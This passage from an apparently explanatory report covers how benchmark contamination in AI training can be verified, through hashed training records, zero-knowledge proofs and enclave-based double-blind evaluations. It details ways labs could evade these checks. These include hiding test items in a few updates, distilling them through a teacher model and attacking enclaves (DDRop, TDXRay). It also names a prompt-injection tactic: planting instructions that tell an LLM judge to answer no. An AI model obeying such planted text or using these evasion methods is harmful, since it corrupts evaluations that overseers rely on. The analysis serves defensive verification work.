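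An evaluator with a copy of the record can hash its own items in the same way and look them up without showing them to the lab, though it has to use the lab's tokeniser. The windows start at every token, so the check finds any exact copy of at least L tokens, about half the length that a Data Portrait needs. The project's public leaderboard puts the hashes into a Bloom filter, which lets visitors query a run's training data quickly.

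Liu and Sharma describe the record as privacy-preserving, but it would reveal a great deal about a secret corpus. Anyone who has it can test guesses offline. If it lists the rolling hashes in order, as the paper's definition does, they hardly need to guess. In the toy example, subtracting 10 × 84 from 46 cancels the two tokens that the windows share. What remains, modulo 97, is

(last token) − 30 × (first token) = 79.

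Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, only a first token of 4 and a last token of 5 fit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 61-bit prime, there would still almost always be only one matching pair, and finding it would take at most 100,000 trials. Someone could recover nearly the whole corpus this way.

Hashing each value again with a cryptographic hash would prevent this calculation, but not ordinary guessing. To keep its corpus secret, a lab would have to give the record to a trusted checker, or put the hashes in a keyed filter and prove that the filter matches the record. At eight bytes per hash, the record for 10^13 tokens would also be 80 TB, although a verifier can process it as a stream without storing it all.

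### How many invalid updates get through

Liu and Sharma prove that a record with at least k invalid updates passes with probability at most ε^k, where ε is the largest chance that any one invalid update goes unnoticed. If a replay always exposes an invalid update, ε is 1 minus the replay rate. The table gives examples.

| Invalid updates | Chance of passing, 1% replayed | Chance of passing, 10% replayed |
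|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 460 | 1% | practically none |

These odds are poor for catching a leaked benchmark because benchmarks are small. The example test set of 1,000 items contains 100,000 tokens, and large training runs often process millions of tokens in one update. A lab could put the entire test into a single update with a 99% chance of escaping detection. If it repeated the test in ten updates, the chance would still be 90%.

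In their experiments, Liu and Sharma almost always detected undeclared data once there was enough of it to matter in a poisoning attack. But they spread that data evenly over the run, which makes many updates invalid. A lab that wanted to cheat would concentrate the data in a few updates, so that fewer would be invalid.

The guarantee is weaker still if the lab changes only the parameters, in a way the fingerprint can't detect, and leaves the optimiser state correct. A replay then finds the change only if the one weight it picks to compare directly is among those altered. If the lab changed 1,000 weights in a two-billion-parameter model, each replay would have a one in two million chance of finding the change.

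Such changes may be hard to exploit. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's output on chosen sequences while keeping its fingerprint and normal behaviour the same. The fingerprint exposed every attempt they report, but a better attack may exist.

The lab must also be unable to try again, so the verifier registers each run before it starts and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a lab caught by a replay could restart and hope for a luckier draw.

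### Overheads and the signing program

The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When Liu and Sharma trained a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two processors, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Much of the extra copying happened while the processors were exchanging data. Frontier training runs use thousands of processors, and it remains to be seen whether the overhead stays this low at that scale.

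The harder problem is that the program that signs the records runs on the lab's own computers. A lab that extracted the program's secret keys could sign a record of a training run that never took place. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which scrambles it so that the lab can run it but can't easily understand it or extract the keys.

Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they assume the obfuscation holds and did not commission a full security audit. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it could not do so in eight hours. That is weak evidence that the obfuscation would stop a company with skilled engineers and months to spare. Their formal proof assumes a stronger safeguard, a cryptographic proof that the signing program ran unaltered. Sealed hardware could serve a similar purpose.

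A lab could also hide test items in the training code, so that they wouldn't have to appear in any batch. The system therefore measures the size of the compiled code. But 100,000 tokens take up only about 200 kB, so the limit on code size would have to be tight.

### Proving every update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lab can use one to prove that it obtained the parameters by running the declared training procedure on the committed data. The proof covers every update, so the lab can't hide test items in a single update. It needs no obfuscated program, and the verifier sees neither the data nor the weights.

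The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Proof systems handle addition and multiplication well, but neural networks also use operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the lab commit to the sign and size of each number that enters a ReLU, so that the proof can express the operation as ordinary arithmetic. These commitments also separate the layers from one another, which lets the lab combine the proofs for many layers and updates into one. For a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, producing the proof took less than a second per update.

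That is fast for a proof but very slow at the scale of a language model. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and examples, counting each token as one example, proving a two-billion-parameter training run on 10^13 tokens would take about a million years on one machine. The training would take roughly ten years on one modern processor. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal to speed up proving with dedicated hardware.

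Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. In Proof-of-Learning, for example, the lab logs its batches and intermediate models, and a verifier reruns some of the steps. The verifier accepts small differences because different computers round numbers differently. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses that tolerance to produce valid logs that omit a chosen training example, by finding other batches with nearly the same effect. Training Witnesses makes this harder because it repeats the update on the same hardware, where the results should be identical.

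Choi and colleagues (2023) instead used the fact that a model briefly memorizes the data it has just been trained on. Their method can confirm that a lab used the data it declared, but in Liu and Sharma's tests it did not reliably detect data that the lab had added.

Some of these methods rest on cryptography that now looks less secure. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's inference that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably affected, while *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) cites a newspaper report that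 standard RSA keys are not. If Valsorda is right, a lab could falsify commitments built on those curves, and an evaluator could recover the secret key behind a keyed filter that uses them. Merkle trees do not depend on elliptic curves, because they need only a secure hash function.

### Ways around a valid record

Even a perfect record covers only the run it describes. Training Witnesses accepts any starting model, because developers often fine-tune existing ones. A lab could train a model on the test questions, use it as the starting point and then record a run that excludes them. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect the starting model, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights which questions it has seen. It is safer to begin the record with random weights that the verifier can generate from a public seed, and to cover every later stage of training.

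Test content can also reach the model through another model. Suppose a lab trains a teacher model on the test items and has it write explanations and practice problems for the model it intends to release. The record would truthfully list all of this synthetic text, but none of it has to share L consecutive tokens with a test item. The Olmo 3 experiments showed that rewritten items can sometimes help a model almost as much as exact copies. Recording the teacher's training as well would solve this problem only if the lab had trained the teacher itself.

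Small edits defeat the record's hashes, as they do other exact-match checks. A lab that changed one in every L tokens could declare the edited items, and the replays would still succeed, because it did train on the declared text.

Luck and colleagues found a related weakness in cryptographic audits of models. A lab that knows the audit data in advance can design training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but performs badly elsewhere. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. They conclude that secure audits are unlikely with public test sets, or with reused test sets whose contents the lab mostly knows. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing new items after the lab has committed to its model.

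## Double-blind evaluations: running the check inside sealed hardware

New items stay private only until the evaluator first uses them. Most labs offer their models through an API, an interface to the lab's own servers, so an evaluator running a benchmark this way sends the lab every question in plain text. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* treats any item sent to an API as compromised for the lab's later models, unless the lab has promised not to train on it. Even a well-meaning lab can't easily filter the items out, because it usually doesn't know which prompts belong to a benchmark.

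*TRUCE* cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through an interface that didn't rule out reuse for training. The total was about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey doesn't show that OpenAI trained on these items, only that they may have been exposed. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this exposure with the SAT, the American college admissions test. A student remembers only a little of the exam, whereas an API receives each question in full and can log it.

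A contract can forbid the lab from keeping the prompts, but the evaluator can't check whether the lab complies, and a copy may be left in a log by accident.

### What OpenAI can see of FrontierMath

A lab sometimes has the test items because it paid for them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it originally commissioned. It could see the statements and solutions for 250 of them and would receive only the statements for the other 50.

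The benchmark has since grown. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version, released in June 2026, which has 338 problems, 12 of them public. It states that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset of the benchmark". Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a breakdown for the previous version:

| | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
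|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 48 | 28 | 28 |

For Tiers 1–3, the holdout hides only 53 solutions, and OpenAI could pay mathematicians to work those out. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are better protected, but if Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on them through OpenAI's API, the company's servers receive the problem statements too.

A holdout allows a rough test for contamination. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Because the smaller group on Tiers 1–3 had only 53 problems, the gap there would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, so the comparison could miss a substantial advantage.

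Epoch AI acknowledges that confidence in the results of OpenAI's models has fallen because OpenAI is the only AI company with access. Epoch AI has committed to owning its future benchmarks and offering all AI companies equitable access.

### How an enclave works

An enclave offers a way to test a model without showing the lab the questions or the evaluator the model. Both sides send their data to a protected part of a machine, where an agreed program processes it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can each protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete software computer running on a shared server. As *Double Blind Evals* explains, the protection has four parts:

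1. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Someone who reads the memory from outside sees only ciphertext.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it. The chip signs these hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed list is an attestation report.
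3. The developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and the same hash. Otherwise, the report would show that the enclave was running some fixed program but not what the program did.
4. Before sending any data, each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. It then encrypts its data with a public key from the report. Only the enclave has the matching private key.

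*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, stresses that an attestation report shows which code the machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. If the approved program has a bug that writes test questions to an unprotected log, the report will still be valid. Users also can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because the manufacturer keeps them secret.

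### The Gemini pilot

*Double Blind Evals* reports a pilot in which outside organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without giving Google their questions. The model ran in Google's cloud on an Nvidia H100 processor attached to a machine protected by Intel TDX. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, supplied the program that managed the exchange.

The industry consortium MLCommons provided prompts from AILuminate, its safety benchmark. They came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in that country's context. OpenMined's earlier trial, with the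 UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024, was much smaller and ran the older GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset.

The pilot also had to handle hidden code. Google's program for running the model contains trade secrets, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. OpenMined's solution lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts obey this rule and runs nothing until both parties have approved the code.

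Google couldn't apply the rule to everything, because Gemini uses some proprietary functions that aren't in open-source libraries and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because the build process needs Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore depended on Google for the model, the data centre and much of the evidence that the enclave was secure. The pilot gives good protection against accidental leaks, but much less against a cloud company determined to read the prompts.

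### What the enclave costs

*Double Blind Evals* cites an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead but did not measure it in the pilot. *TRUCE* measured the overhead on an H100 and found 1% for Llama 2 7B but 18% for BERT, a much smaller model. Fixed overhead probably takes up a larger share of the running time in short jobs.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor. They had to compress Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight to fit it into the available memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

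| Set-up in *Attestable Audits* | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave took 48 times as long as the graphics processor, mostly because the language model was running on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself slightly more than doubled the running time. Even the slowest set-up is practical for a small test. At these rates, it would take about 15 hours to process the example test set of 100,000 tokens.

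Schnabl and colleagues also publish the result with a signed statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the test program. A user can later check that a service is running the model that took the test, which prevents a company from submitting one model for testing and selling another. In *Double Blind Evals*, the main obstacle shifts from computing time to negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

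### Scanning a corpus in an enclave

These three systems run a model on test items, and none of them searches training data. The design below is an inference from how they work. It would allow a full corpus scan in which the lab never sees the items and the evaluator never sees the corpus:

1. The two sides agree on a matching program, such as decon, along with its settings and the results it may release. Each side builds the program from source and notes its hash.
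2. An operator starts the enclave, and both sides check the attestation report.
3. The evaluator sends the encrypted items, from which the enclave builds an index in its memory.
4. The lab sends the corpus as an encrypted stream. The enclave decrypts each piece, scans it and discards it. It also hashes the pieces as they pass and compares the final hash with one that the lab has published, which ties the result to a declared corpus.
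5. The enclave releases only the agreed results, signed together with the hashes of the corpus, the items and the program. Then it shuts down, which destroys the rest.

The time required seems reasonable. At decon's published speed of about 10 GB per minute, one machine would need just under three days to scan a corpus of 10^13 tokens, which is roughly 40 TB of text. Even if running inside the enclave doubled the time, the scan would take less than six days, and ten machines could share the work. The machine would have to read the corpus at about 170 MB per second, which a few hard drives can supply, so the lab could send encrypted drives to the machine's location and release the key only to the enclave.

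Unlike a filter, the enclave has both texts in readable form, so decon can score whole items there as it does on open data. The enclave can also plant known copies of test items in the stream to confirm that decon finds them.

A scan is also easier to verify than the Gemini pilot, because it needs neither the model nor the lab's secret code. Every line of the matching program can be public. Adding the model would, however, let the enclave run the test, leave out the contaminated items and release only the corrected score, so that nobody learned which items had matched.

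The results can still leak information if the lab or the evaluator repeats the check with small changes. Each side can limit the number of repeats by refusing to send its data again. The operator can't rerun the check with stored copies, because the enclave creates new keys each time it starts and can't decrypt data meant for an earlier session.

Timing could also leak matches. Decon takes longer on a document when it finds a match, so a lab that sends documents one at a time could look for delays. To prevent this, the enclave would have to accept data in large blocks at a fixed pace. The enclave also can't return a cleaned corpus without revealing which documents it removed, because the lab could compare it with the original.

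### Running a judge for paraphrases

Inside an enclave, a language model can find paraphrases by reading a test item beside a training passage and deciding whether they ask the same thing. A Bloom filter can't do this because it stores no text. At the speed *TRUCE* measured for Llama 2 7B in an enclave, judging the 100,000 candidate pairs for the example test set would take about an hour and a half, compared with two weeks using cryptography. If the pairs are longer than the 100-token inputs *TRUCE* used, it would take a few hours.

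Finding the candidates is the larger job. If the lab has already turned its 10^10 passages into vectors, an enclave could read the resulting 10 TB or so in about three hours at 1 GB per second. But the lab could supply false vectors for contaminated passages. Recomputing a random sample inside the enclave would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a few hundred false vectors among ten billion. To rule them out, the enclave would have to compute all the vectors itself, which would take roughly 1,600 processor-days, going by the speed of the Olmo 3 search.

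In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe a system they built to compare private data by meaning in this way. In one example, two banks each have a secret list of suspicious accounts. One list mentions a customer "making sub-$10k deposits" and the other an account "splitting deposits below threshold". Exact matching finds nothing in common, but a language model detects the same pattern in both. They report that running such models with cryptography alone takes hundreds of seconds per token.

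They also found that the model can reveal private inputs in its answers, so they trained it to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites risky output. A contamination check can use a simpler safeguard. The judge only has to answer yes or no, so software can discard any other output and count the answers.

A dishonest lab might still try to influence the judge by adding instructions to its documents, such as a line telling any reader to answer no. The evaluator could test for this by having the enclave insert known paraphrases into randomly chosen documents and checking that the judge still recognises them.

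### Attacks that need access to the machine

An enclave gives only partial protection against someone with physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that AMD's design assumes the host will not tamper with the hardware. If a lab ran the scan in its own data centre, the test's owner would therefore have to trust the lab not to tamper with the machine, even though the lab has a reason to want the questions.

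Researchers published three attacks of this kind in 2025, named WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another term for an enclave.) Each uses a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The first two worked only on an older type of memory, but SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on the current type, defeats the latest Intel and AMD protections and breaks attestation for Nvidia's processors.

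TEE.fail exploits a regularity in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn secrets from repeated patterns. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes the attack as cheap and says it takes about three minutes, although the attacker must also control the operating system. A lab with its own server would easily meet that condition.

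The manufacturers replied that they don't design these products to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

A newer attack goes further and alters what the processor reads. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. An evaluator who trusted a forged report could send the whole test to a machine that wasn't protecting it. The device runs at the memory's full speed and takes only minutes to install, though the attacker also needs control of the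 server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

### Attacks through software

Other attacks need no device. *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious host software can read and change the memory of an AMD enclave or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, recovers protected data left in the processor's cache, and AMD has registered it as a vulnerability. When a firmware update can fix a flaw, the evaluator can reject any machine whose attestation report shows an older version.

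The attack most relevant to private prompts is TDXRay, from Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026). It lets the host reconstruct what a user typed without decrypting anything. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokeniser looks up each word or piece of a word in a table. The host can't read the table, but it can work out the tokens by observing which parts of memory the tokeniser uses. This happens on the main processor, so protecting the graphics processor doesn't help. All three Intel processors they tested were vulnerable. Intel excludes this kind of leak from the security guarantees of TDX, which the Gemini pilot used.

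The same method could work against a corpus scan. Decon looks up every n-gram in a table of test items, and the lab knows which text it is sending. If the lab could also watch accesses to the table, it could see which passages matched. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses look the same whatever the input, and found the slowdown acceptable. A matching program would need to hide accesses to its index in a similar way, and the slowdown might be much greater because it makes far more look-ups than a tokeniser does for one prompt.

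A valid attestation report can also come from the wrong server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research showing that an attacker can redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the user noticing. Attestation checks which software is running but not where the server is. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

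In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in current cryptography. AMD's chips sign their reports with a 384-bit elliptic-curve scheme, and if that scheme is among the affected algorithms, someone could forge a report without touching the machine.

### Who could host the machine

These attacks make the choice of host more important than the choice of chip. The lab shouldn't host the scan, because it could gain from learning the items. If the evaluator hosted it, the lab would have the same worry about its corpus. But even a brief breach could expose all 1,000 test items, which fit into about 400 kB, while an attacker would need much longer to copy 40 TB of training data.

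An independent cloud company could host the hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, because somebody has to install a device on the machine. But several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in labs that do. A national AI safety institute or an independent auditor would have less reason to help either side, but it would need to be able to secure the hardware. The enclave would still be useful there, since the host's staff couldn't simply open the files.

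Running the scan on two kinds of enclave, at two sites, would make a false result harder to produce. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also weaken confidentiality, because breaking either machine would reveal the data.

Because the scan takes only a few days, the two sides could also guard the server together. They could inspect it, seal it in a room without a network connection and have people from both sides watch it until the scan ends. The watch would have to be continuous, because an attacker needs only minutes to install a device like the one used in DDRop. The evaluator would bring the encrypted items on a drive, so nobody could redirect them to another machine.
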